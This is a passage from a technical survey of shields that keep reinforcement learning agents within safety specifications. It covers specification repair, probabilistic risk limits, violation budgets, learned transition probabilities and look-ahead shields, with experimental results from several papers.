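For the experiments, Georgescu and colleagues simulated a mine in which water flows in at a randomly changing rate and the price of electricity switches between 1 and 4. The agent loses reward for high water, for pumping (more when the price is high) and for switching the pump on or off. Methane and high water never coincided during training, but could in deployment. The agents learned for 200,000 steps with DQN, a standard algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the return of each action. The table gives the average reward and the share of runs that satisfied the repaired guarantees.

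| Controller | Reward, training | Kept the rules, training | Reward, deployment | Kept the rules, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a shield | −883 | 0% | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with static shield | −807 | 100% | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with adaptive shield | −807 | 100% | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller, original rules | −850 | 100% | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −828 | 100% | −1,018 | 100% |

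The static shield in the table enforces both guarantees wherever it can. Where they conflict, it lets the agent's action through, much as a shield in the paradise state does. It kept the rules in every training run but in no deployment run. Since it enforces the rules everywhere else, its failures must come from the conflict states, where the pump ran after methane and high water had appeared together, which is the failure most likely to blow up the mine.

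The adaptive shield kept the rules in every run and scored 18 points less than the static one in deployment. With standard errors of 7 and 10, that gap may be due to chance. The fixed controller built from the repaired rules was just as safe but scored about 250 points less than the adaptive shield. The fixed controller cannot pump early while electricity is cheap. Two methods that train an agent to keep a cost low, without a shield, kept the rules throughout training and in about 1% of deployment runs.

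No controller can satisfy the original guarantees when both readings are on, so Georgescu and colleagues scored the runs against the repaired guarantees, which the adaptive shield also ends up enforcing. The result is good evidence that the repair loop works as intended, but it doesn't test whether the loop would pick the right repair in a mine where nobody had worked it out beforehand.

The second test changed how fast the submarine uses oxygen in *Seaquest*. In the model, the submarine uses one unit per step under water, out of at most 64. In deployment, it used two units per step once the supply had fallen to 48. At the greatest depth, 92, the submarine needs 92 / 4 = 23 steps to surface, so the original shield lets it stay down until it has 24 units left. At the faster rate, it needs 47 units.

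The agents learned with PPO, another standard algorithm, for 10 million steps. Without a shield, they kept the oxygen rule in 19% of training episodes and no deployment episodes. The shield computed from the original model kept it in every training episode but failed in every deployment episode. The adaptive shield kept it in every deployment episode. Its average reward fell from 225 in training to 59 in deployment, which Georgescu and colleagues attribute to the harder game and to the agent having trained under the old conditions. A shield built in advance from the repaired specification also kept the rule every time and earned 76, but the difference from the adaptive shield's 59 is well within the margin of error. The two cost-based methods were safe in both settings but earned only about 20 because they learned to take hardly any risks.

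Two features of this test made repair easier than it may be elsewhere. The published repair log contains a variable called "faster_rate", so the specification already had a way to express what went wrong. The learning program can only rearrange the variables it has, so it could not have repaired a silent mismatch such as the crane. The change also came early, at depth 35 in the log, from which the submarine can surface in nine steps using 18 units of oxygen. If the rate had doubled when the submarine was at the bottom with 24 units left, no repair could have saved it, and the loop would have had to weaken the oxygen rule itself.

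### Who may weaken a guarantee?

In *Seaquest*, the repair kept the oxygen rule and deleted two goals about rescuing divers, which few people would object to. In the mine, the choice is between two safety rules, and logic cannot settle it. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) illustrate this in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* by writing the two candidates as G(a → X c) and G(b → X ¬c). Neither formula implies the other, so neither is the stronger one to keep. The second is clearly the one to keep once a reader knows that a is high water, b is methane and c is the pump. The paper concludes that an algorithm should give both candidates to someone who understands the mine. The 2025 work also relied on people for this knowledge, and they assumed that pumping in methane was the greater danger.

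A program that stops at the first workable repair may also give up more guarantees than necessary. The 2026 paper's example is a controller that grants two devices access to a shared connection on a chip, assuming that nobody ever locks the connection. After a lock, an earlier repair method that the adaptive shield builds on deletes both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. Assuming instead that every lock eventually ends would have been enough to keep all the guarantees.

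The newer method therefore searches much more widely. For the mine, it went through 3,762 realizable specifications and 809 unrealizable ones, and merged the best into a single repair. Georgescu and colleagues count it as a success that nobody has to choose between the guarantees, but the formulas they list look dangerous. The high-water rule is unchanged, while the methane rule gains an exception that lets the pump run after methane if methane and high water are both present at that moment. The repair also replaces assumption 2 with the assumption that the two never coincide while the pump is running. This assumption makes the exception impossible, and their comparison rates the guarantees as equivalent to the originals. In a real mine, however, switching on a pump does not remove methane, so the assumption could fail and the exception would then let the pump run in methane.

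In each step, the environment sets the readings and then the controller sets the pump. Suppose both readings come on. If the controller leaves the pump off, the high-water rule will require it to run in the next step, and the methane rule will forbid that unless both readings are still on. The environment can then force a violation by turning them off. If the controller starts the pump immediately, the exception covers it, the new assumption becomes false, and the controller has no further obligations. The controller can therefore satisfy the specification only by starting the pump in methane.

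The 2026 paper warns that designers may choose assumptions because they make a specification realizable and not because they are true. A program that searches for realizable specifications has the same tendency, so someone has to read its output. There is usually time for this, because Georgescu and colleagues say their search is too slow to run during operation and suggest anticipating failures and computing the repairs beforehand. In *Seaquest*, the shield built in advance did at least as well as the one repaired during the run. A program could reasonably drop a goal such as rescuing a diver without approval, but a person should approve any weakening of a rule against explosions, ideally before the mine opens. Ranking every guarantee in advance would be harder because, as Georgescu and colleagues note, industrial specifications are large and the people responsible may not know the details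 well enough.

### Learning a way back

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, leave the rules as they are and try to bring the system back to where the model applies. They use a theorem prover to show that a set of actions is safe under given equations of motion, and derive two checks from the proof. The model monitor tests whether the change from the last state to the new one, given the action taken, is consistent with the equations. The controller monitor lists the actions that the proof covers. The agent must choose from this list if the change fits the model, but may choose any action if it doesn't.

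This resembles the paradise state, but the model monitor runs at every step, so the restrictions return as soon as a change fits the model. In one variant, the agent also gets a reward during unrestricted periods for moving closer to the states the model describes, so it learns to return to them.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another car. In 5% of cases, the simulator pushed the two cars 2 units closer together, which the model does not allow. They then tried the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. The policies trained with monitors crashed from between 3 and 7 of these states, depending on the length of training, while those of an ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,500. But the monitored car was mostly safe because it braked too much. It lost the car in front from more than 12,000 starting states and followed it steadily from fewer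 than 500. The ordinary learner followed steadily from even fewer.

In experiments that Fulton and Platzer call preliminary, rewarding the agent for returning to the model reduced crashes only slightly, from 3 to 2 with disturbances in 5% of cases, from 18 to 16 at 25% and from 41 to 34 at 50%. These counts are small. The approach also suits temporary disturbances, such as a push to the car, after which the model's equations hold again. A worn valve stays worn, so the tank's model is accurate only while the valve is closed, and an agent that stayed within the model would let the tank run dry.

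Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, handle lasting differences between the model and the environment by starting with several candidate models, each with its own proof. They generate candidates by changing a model and its proof together, for instance by adding noise or letting a stationary obstacle move. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. They prove that the agent never violates the safety property if an accurate model is among the candidates.

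In the tank, the candidates might be valves that let in exactly 2, 3 or 4 litres a second. The agent may then open the valve only when the level is at most 87 litres, because 87 + 3 × 4 = 99. If the true rate is 3, the level rises by 3 litres in a second without outflow, which rules out the 2-litre valve. It rises by 2 litres in a second with 1 litre of outflow, which rules out the 4-litre valve. Only the true model then remains, and the limit rises to 90. Another version of the algorithm favours safe actions that distinguish between the candidates, so the agent drops needless restrictions sooner.

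Fulton and Platzer tested this on the car-following problem, with an unknown factor that changed how strongly the car responded to the controls. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and earned more reward than their 2018 method, which had 204 crashes.

If the true rate is 5 litres, the guarantee no longer applies. Opening the valve at 87 litres can bring the tank to 102, and a rise of 5 litres in one second rules out all three candidate models. The algorithm then looks for actions that are safe under every remaining model. Since no models remain, every action qualifies, and the agent is back in the paradise state.

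The same can happen if the environment changes after the agent has settled on a model. With a healthy valve that lets in 2 litres, a single second with 1 litre of outflow rules out the other two candidates, and the limit rises to 93. If the valve later wears out and lets in 3 litres, the agent may open it at 93 and read 96 a second later, which no remaining model explains. Fulton and Platzer restore all the candidates whenever the agent starts a new part of its task, such as when a car has crossed an intersection and approaches a pedestrian. An engineer could restore them for the tank after every maintenance check, but the agent would then have to return to the limit of 87 litres until it had ruled out the wrong models again.

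## Can a shield enforce a limit on accepted risk?

A worn valve makes a shield fail because the model is wrong. If the model is exact, including its probabilities, a shield that rules out every bad state never fails, but in many environments it also blocks most of what the agent could usefully do.

Such a shield must assume that the wind may blow at every step, so it closes every cell from which gusts could drive the delivery drone into a building, including some several cells from the wall. Parts that can break raise the same problem. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model in which sensors never fail is too optimistic, while one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an absolute shield in a corridor of 5 by 3 cells with slippery patches and a pit. The shield allowed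 only 2% of the choices made by an agent that maximized reward alone.

Designers can instead cap the risk over a fixed number of steps, the horizon. A cap without a horizon would be almost as strict as absolute safety, because a risk of 0.1% per step adds up to 63% over 1,000 steps and approaches certainty with more steps. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

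### A drone in the wind

To build a shield of this kind, Könighofer and colleagues compute x(s, h), the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state s within h steps. It is the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible:

```
x(s, h) = 1                                        if s is bad
x(s, 0) = 0                                        if s is not bad
x(s, h) = min over a of  Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1)    otherwise
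```

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The shield permits an action if its sum is at most a threshold ε. Computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Könighofer and colleagues tested such shields on a drone that delivers a package among buildings. Each grid cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone in that direction. The horizon was 20 steps, and the threshold ε was 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which carries a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With ε = 0, it flew all the way around the buildings and received a lower reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than the unshielded agent. It also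 learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or with ε = 0. Collisions during training became rarer as ε fell.

This is a good argument for accepting some risk. But the plots count collisions over the whole of training, so they do not show whether the risk on a single flight stays within the 3% or 5% limit, and the shield's rule does not ensure that it does.

### Four small risks

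Könighofer and colleagues use a small example to show why enforcing a risk limit is difficult. An agent passes through four states, S0 to S3, and chooses action A or B in each. A always leads safely to the next state. B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the next state. The specification allows a total risk of 0.1 over the four steps, so the agent can take B at most once. Should the shield permit B in S1?

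It could permit B because the agent can still take A in S2 and S3, which keeps the risk from S1 onwards at 0.1. This is the rule behind the drone's shield. But the same reasoning applies in every state, so the agent may take B four times, for a total risk of

```
1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439
```

or about 34%, more than three times the limit.

The shield could also permit B in S1 only if the agent did not take it in S0. This enforces the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. Alternatively, the shield could always block B. That works here, but in general it leads to states where the shield blocks every action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues choose the rule that considers only future risk, and acknowledge that it can violate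 the specification.

Absolute shields avoid this problem because every action they permit has zero risk, so the total risk is also zero. Small positive risks accumulate. Suppose the drone flies beside a wall for 20 steps, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind blows it into the wall, and it could turn away without risk at any moment. With ε = 0.05, the shield permits all 20 steps, and the total risk is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

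A short horizon causes a related failure, because it hides risks that lie further ahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent chooses between two roads and then stays on its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other earns more, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state along the way. The risk threshold was 5%. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent always ended up on the safe road. With any horizon from 6 to 75 steps, it took the risky road and violated the specification in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as an unshielded agent. By the time the danger comes within a horizon that short, the agent can no longer change roads.

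A longer horizon costs reward. In another of their environments, the agent collects rewards close to a gravity well that may drag it in. Lengthening the horizon from 6 to 100 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 4.0%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 8.3. (These shields estimated the transition probabilities while the agent explored, so not every violation in the study comes from the horizon.)

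### Measuring each action against the safest one

A fixed threshold has another drawback: in some states every action is risky, and the threshold would block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield permits action a in state s if

```
δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s
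```

where risk(s, a) is the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. The number δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at δ = 0 it blocks nothing, and at δ = 0.5 it permits any action with up to twice the lowest risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of actions. Designers can also change δ while the agent is running. Jansen and colleagues lower it when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterwards.

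The δ-shield was tested in Pac-Man with a horizon of 10 steps. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts it won 7% and 1%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won none either way. A 10-step horizon is too short to keep several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. The shield still raised the average score in every maze.

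A δ-shield can help a great deal, but it does not limit the total risk. Suppose the example above had a fifth step with an unavoidable risk of 10%. The lowest possible risk in each of the first four states is then 10%, and taking B once and A afterwards has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Half of 19% is less than 10%, so a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 permits B in all four states, and the total risk can reach 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Without the fifth step, the same shield is too strict. A then has no risk, and half of B's 10% risk is more than 0, so the shield blocks B everywhere, although the limit allows it once.

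Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. They also consider a stricter rule that would cap the risk under the worst possible later choices. In the original four-step example, this rule would block both actions in S0, because even after A, the agent could take B three times, for a risk of 27%.

### Why no shield can do everything

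An absolute shield keeps the agent from ever breaking the specification and never alters a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues use a five-state model to prove that no shield can have both properties when the specification allows a risk strictly between 0 and 1.

Picture the example as a drone flight. The drone starts in s0, and the wind carries it to s1 or s2 with equal probability. In each of these places it has two actions: one lands it safely and the other makes it crash. The two remaining states are "landed" and "crashed". The limit on the risk of a crash is 50%. If the drone doesn't randomize, it has four possible policies:

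| Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Land | 0% | Yes |
| Crash | Land | 50% | Yes |
| Land | Crash | 50% | Yes |
| Crash | Crash | 100% | No |

Suppose the drone arrives in s1 and chooses to crash. If the shield blocks the crash, it also interferes with the policy that crashes in s1 but lands in s2, and that policy respects the limit. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must therefore permit the crash in s1 and, by the same argument, a crash in s2. It then also permits the policy that crashes in both states, which has a risk of 100%.

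The shield cannot tell these policies apart because the drone visits only one of the two places in any flight, while the total risk also depends on what it would have done in the other. Remembering the whole flight doesn't help, and the theorem covers shields that do so. The conflict can arise at limits below 50% too. If the limit is 10%, suppose the wind carries the drone to s1 and s2 with a probability of 10% each and to a safe landing otherwise. Crashing in only one place then gives a risk of 10%, which is within the limit, and crashing in both gives 20%. The conflict disappears only at a limit of zero, because then no safe policy crashes anywhere.

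A program that could read the drone's complete policy in advance could calculate the total risk directly, but it would verify only that policy and would have to start again whenever learning changed it. A shield is attractive because it works for any agent.

### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield has no information about the paths the agent didn't take, so it has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues construct one shield for each extreme assumption.

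The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every other path. It charges the agent only for the risks it takes on the current one:

```
incurred risk = Σ (probability of the path so far)
                  × (lowest risk after the choice − lowest risk before it)
```

The sum includes the choice the agent is proposing. The shield permits the choice if the incurred risk is at most the limit minus the lowest risk possible at the start. In the four-step example, an agent that takes B in S0 incurs a risk of 0.1, which reaches the limit. A second B would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the sum to 0.19, so the shield blocks it. In the five-state example, however, a crash in either s1 or s2 adds only 0.5 × 1, which is within the limit. The shield therefore permits both, and the total risk can be 100%. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes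 with a safe policy. However, it guarantees only that the choices along any single path fit some safe policy, so the total risk across all paths may exceed the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would take the riskiest actions everywhere else. It permits a risky choice only if the total risk would still stay within the limit. At the start of the four-step example, the worst possible risk is 34%. Each time the agent takes A, this figure falls, to 27%, 19% and then 10%, so the shield permits B only in S3, after three safe steps. In the five-state example, it permits no crash. The pessimistic shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it is so strict that in the experiments it permitted the same actions as an absolute shield.

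Saturated shields lie between these extremes. A saturated shield keeps the limit, and no other shield that keeps the limit permits all the same policies and more. In the five-state example, one saturated shield permits a crash in s1 and blocks it in s2, and another does the reverse. Others split the allowance, for instance by letting the drone crash with a probability of up to 50% in each of these states. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields exist for every MDP and every limit. But there are usually many, each of which interferes with different safe policies, so a person or an algorithm has to choose one. The proof doesn't include a method for finding one.

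### Building a shield from experience

Heck and colleagues instead offer a procedure that approaches a saturated shield. It begins with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed, each stored with the history that led to it. For each entry, the procedure calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield also permitted this choice. If that risk is within the limit, the shield permits the choice from then on. Otherwise, the shield stays the same. The order of the log matters because a useless choice near the beginning can use up the risk allowance that a valuable later choice would have needed.

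In the online version, the shield can also start permitting more choices while the agent is working. It updates only after an episode, which is one complete run of the task, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may permit it from the next episode on.

Updating the shield at every step lets the agent use a newly approved choice at once, but Heck and colleagues prove that this can break the limit even though every shield along the way is safe. In the five-state example, suppose the wind carries the drone to s1, where it proposes to crash. Permitting a crash in s1 alone gives a total risk of 50%, which is within the limit, so the procedure permits it and the drone crashes. If the wind had carried the drone to s2, the procedure would have permitted a crash there for the same reason. Each updated shield keeps the limit on its own, but which one applies depends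 on the wind, so the drone crashes either way. If the shield stays fixed for the whole episode, the same rules apply on every path, including those the drone doesn't take.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in the corridor, in two drone-delivery tasks on grids of 13 by 8 and 21 by 15 cells, and in a power-management task in which a device serves as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. They combined each task with three agents (one greedy for reward, one trained to be cautious, one random) and three limits, for 36 cases in total. For comparison, they ran an absolute shield and a variant of the δ-shield that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio. The ratio version was no use here because every task had a way to avoid all risk, so it blocked every risky choice, as in the four-step example.

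The table shows results for the greedy agent. The first figure in each cell is the total risk and the second is the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

| Task and limit | Absolute shield | Difference-based δ-shield | Online shield | Shield from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 20% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 94% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management, 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, about 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
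| Small drone grid, 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, about 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Large drone grid, 20% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 cases. In the power-management task it did not restrict the greedy agent, whose risk was 47.9% even when the limit was 1%. On the large drone grid it did better than the new shields because it was more permissive and still stayed within the limit, but a designer can't count on that.

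The new shields kept risk within the limit and often permitted much more than the absolute shield did, but they also interfered slightly when they didn't need to. The greedy agent in the corridor has a risk of only 12.5% without any shield, well within the 20% limit, but the shield built from a log still overruled about 3% of its choices. In the power-management task, though, the absolute shield already permitted 98% of the timid agent's choices, and neither the online shield nor the shield built from a log permitted more. On the drone grids, these two shields permitted the random agent hardly anything that the absolute shield had blocked. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history, so most of what the shield has approved never comes up again. Heck and colleagues say this need for data is the main weakness of their approach. They also tried shields that use only the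 current state instead of the history. These learned faster in the power-management task but were considerably stricter in many other cases.

Computation was not an obstacle at this scale. The slowest shield answered about 700 queries per second, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield in the same task. The log contained a million steps of the agent's behaviour, though in most cases the shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

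### Letting the agent plan its risk

The impossibility theorem depends on the shield having no information about the agent's plans for other paths. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by making the agent declare those plans. Every state comes with a number q, the violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still run from there. At the start, q equals the limit. Together with an action a, the agent announces a budget q(s′) for every state s′ that might come next, and the shield accepts the announcement if

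```
Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q      and      q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′
```

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest risk possible from s′, and it is 1 for a bad state. Under the first condition, the sum of the budgets, weighted by their probabilities, may not exceed the agent's current budget. The second prevents the agent from setting a budget that no policy could meet.

In the four-step example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the bad state uses up 0.1 × 1, the whole budget, so the agent has to take A from S1 onward. If it takes A, it carries the whole budget forward. It may also randomize: taking B with a probability of one half uses 0.05, which leaves a budget of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, for the next state.

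The five-state example works the same way, with a starting budget of 0.5. The agent must announce its budgets for s1 and s2 before the wind blows, and since each state has a probability of one half, the two budgets may add up to at most 1. An agent that plans to crash in only one of these states can announce 1 for that state and 0 for the other. An agent that plans to crash in both would need to announce 1 for each, which the shield rejects. The shield therefore allows all the safe policies in the earlier table and blocks the unsafe one.

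Like the 2026 shield for merged states, this one keeps the limit whatever policy the agent learns. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns a shield that receives only the agent's choices on the current path and must leave every safe policy alone without knowing which one it faces. Under a budget shield, the agent declares in advance how it will divide the risk among the paths, including those it will never take. The optimality result means that for every safe policy, there is some way of declaring budgets that lets the agent behave in the same way. The shield will still interfere with an agent that follows a safe policy but declares the wrong budgets.

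A bad declaration reduces the agent's reward but never its safety. If the drone assigns its whole budget to s1 and then lands in s2, it cannot take a risky shortcut there, even one that would have earned more reward. The agent has to learn to declare budgets well, which makes the task harder because the budgets enlarge both the state space and the action space. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, in their 2026 work on uncertain transition probabilities, use a heuristic to choose the budgets in practice, so the optimality theorem covers what the agent could do under the shield and not necessarily what it learns. The shield is also harder to add to an existing controller. An ordinary post-shield can correct any finished policy, but this one also needs budgets, which someone would have to supply if the policy outputs only actions.

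Value iteration, the usual method for computing the risks β, starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early gives values that are too low. A shield built on these values could accept a budget that no policy can keep to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a variant that also approaches the true value from above.

In experiments from 2025, the risk limits ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the shielded agents kept to them both during and after training. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, where the shield's model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. Two standard methods that train an agent to keep a cost low also learned to respect the limits, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. The shielded agent learned more slowly than an unshielded one, especially on a grid where the unshielded agent went straight up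 through lava to the goal and the shielded one had to find the way across a bridge. The shielded agent needed no more than 100,000 steps on any task.

The limit in all of this work applies to a single episode. If the limit is 1% and an agent takes the full risk allowed in every episode, it will violate the specification about ten times in 1,000 training episodes, even though the shield enforces the limit correctly each time. To keep the risk of any violation over all 1,000 episodes to 1%, a designer would have to set the limit for each episode at about 0.001%, which makes the shield nearly as strict as one that enforces absolute safety.

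## Can the environment's dynamics be learned from data?

A shield that keeps a delivery drone's risk below 5% requires the probability that the wind pushes the drone off course. Nobody knows this probability in advance for a real street, but an engineer can estimate it by flying the same move many times and counting the outcomes. The estimate will contain errors, and the shield's guarantee depends on how the engineer handles them.

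### No accidents in 100 trials

Suppose the drone makes the same move beside a building 100 times and never hits it. The simplest estimate of the crash probability is the number of crashes divided by the number of trials, which is 0. A shield that relies on this point estimate, a single best guess, treats the move as perfectly safe. But if the true probability is 2%, there is still a 13% chance of seeing no crash in 100 trials, and a flight with 20 such moves has a 33% chance of ending in a crash.

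A confidence interval gives a range instead. A procedure for 95% intervals produces a range that contains the true value in at least 95% of cases. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard choice for counts, leaves out every probability so high that a result with this few crashes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and treats very low probabilities in the same way. With no crashes in N trials, its upper end p is

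```
(1 − p)^N = 0.025,   so   p = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)
```

This gives about 3.6% after 100 trials and 0.037% after 10,000. The bound shrinks with more trials but never reaches zero.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build such an interval for every transition that matters for safety. They compute the shield assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals at every step, and apply their violation budgets to that worst case. If every true probability lies inside its interval, the real risk cannot exceed the limit.

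### Many transitions at once

A 95% interval may miss the true value one time in 20, and a shield relies on thousands of intervals at once. One test environment is a 15-by-15 grid with five actions, each of which can lead to up to five cells. That makes up to 5,625 possible transitions, and about 280 of their 95% intervals could miss the true value.

To be 95% sure that no interval misses, the engineer divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of transitions. If the engineer doesn't know which transitions are possible, all 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 count, and each interval may miss with a probability of only 0.00002%. The table shows the effect on a move that has never caused a crash. The last column gives the worst-case risk of a flight with 20 such moves, using the stricter bound.

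| Trials without a crash | Upper bound, one interval | Upper bound, one of 253,125 | Risk over 20 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 80% | about 100% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 15% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 1.6% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 0.16% | 3.2% |

With 1,000 trials or more, the stricter level raises the bound by a factor of only about 4.4, which is a small increase for covering a quarter of a million intervals. The number of trials is the bigger problem. To certify a 5% limit for the 20-move flight, the engineer needs about 6,300 crash-free trials of each move. Testing every action in every cell that many times takes about 7 million moves, which is easy in a simulator but impractical with a real drone.

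### Transitions that never appear

An absolute shield needs to know which transitions are impossible, and data alone cannot show that. No matter how many trials pass without a gust into the wall, the upper end of the estimated interval for that gust's probability stays above zero.

The usual workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition, say 1%. Suppose every trial of a move has ended in the same cell. After 368 trials, the lower end of the 95% interval for that outcome's probability passes 99%. Any other outcome would then have a probability below 1%, so the assumption rules it out. At the stricter confidence level used for the whole grid, this takes about 1,600 trials.

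An engineer can read the minimum probability from a simulator's code, but on a real street it is another environment assumption, and the trials cannot test it. A gust that comes once in a million moves breaks the assumption and will almost certainly not appear in 1,600 trials.

### Point estimates against intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities and served as a reference. Another used point estimates. The remaining two used intervals with an overall confidence of 95%, one knowing in advance which transitions are possible and the other knowing only the minimum probability. Except for the reference, each shield learned from between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples of every action in every state. The tests covered three environments in two variants each:

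| Environment | Safety specification | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 50% |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a cell with a bomb | 50% |
| Grid with bombs, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more | 1% |
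| Pac-Man | Never meet the ghost | 5% |
| Pac-Man, slippery | Never meet the ghost, though 10% of moves go astray | 50% |

With small and medium samples, the shield built on point estimates often violated the limit, although it earned high rewards, for instance in Pac-Man. The shields built on intervals stayed within the limit throughout, but they were overly cautious when samples were small. In slippery Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Elsewhere, they led to low rewards and much less risk than the specification allowed. As the samples grew, the rewards came close to those of the shield with the true probabilities.

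Point estimates of crash risk make a shield less safe than their average error suggests, because choosing the actions with the lowest estimates favors those whose risk is underestimated. If many actions each have a 5% crash risk and are each tried 10 times, about 60% of them will show no crash. The shield then treats these as the safest, and an agent trained to maximize reward will use whichever of them gives the most reward.

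The experiment is better evidence against point estimates than for intervals. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, with three repetitions. Even 45 episodes without a violation give a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 7.9%, which cannot confirm a limit of 5% or 1%. The case for the interval shields therefore depends on the proof, which allows up to a 5% chance that the data are misleading and some interval misses the true value. The shield then has no guarantee, and because its model stays the same, the error affects every episode.

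### Looking ahead in a simulator

If a simulator can supply millions of samples, a shield can also use it directly. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) run the game's own program forward from the current state. The shield tries the possible sequences of the next H actions. It overrides the agent's choice if every sequence starting with that action leads to a violation and at least one sequence starting with a different action does not.

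Checking every sequence of the next H actions needs no abstraction or statistics. With H = 5, two agents trained by standard algorithms no longer broke any of the "shallow" rules, those whose violations the shield can still prevent a few frames beforehand, and they needed no further training. But the computation grows exponentially with H. With four actions to choose from, there are 1,024 sequences of five actions and more than a million of ten. One rule for the game *Bowling* requires looking hundreds of frames ahead.

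The guarantee covers only H steps, so the shield can detect a danger too late, as in the test with the two roads. The shield also needs the simulator at run time, so outside a game its reliability depends on how closely the simulator matches the real environment.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) replaces the simulator with a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. It builds on Dreamer, an agent that compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and learns how actions change it. The paper adds a network that predicts whether a latent state violates the specification.

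Before each action, the shield samples up to 20 imagined futures of a few steps. If more than a set share (15% by default) contain a violation, it tries the other actions until it finds one that seems safe. If it finds none, it picks an action at random. Sampling only futures that the agent is likely to choose saves computation but can miss dangers off the agent's usual path.

The tests used a grid seen through a camera and a car that must stop close to a cliff edge. The car's controls sometimes stick, so it repeats its previous action. Each cell of the table shows the number of violations during training, followed by the average number per test episode.

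| Environment | No shield | Shield with learned model | Look-ahead in the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2,306; 2.25 | 1,262; 0.30 | 0; 0 |
| Changing grids | 15,309; 33.7 | 14,018; 4.5 | 0; 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90; 0 | 58; 0 | 24; 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158; 0.54 | 92; 0.18 | 80; 0.22 |

The learned shield helps a good deal after training but much less during it. On changing grids it prevented only about 8% of training violations. He and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to enter unsafe states to learn what they look like, and that the shield has no formal guarantee because its safety depends on how well the network has modeled the environment. It earned more reward than the look-ahead shield on both kinds of grid (8,084 against 1,938 on the changing ones).

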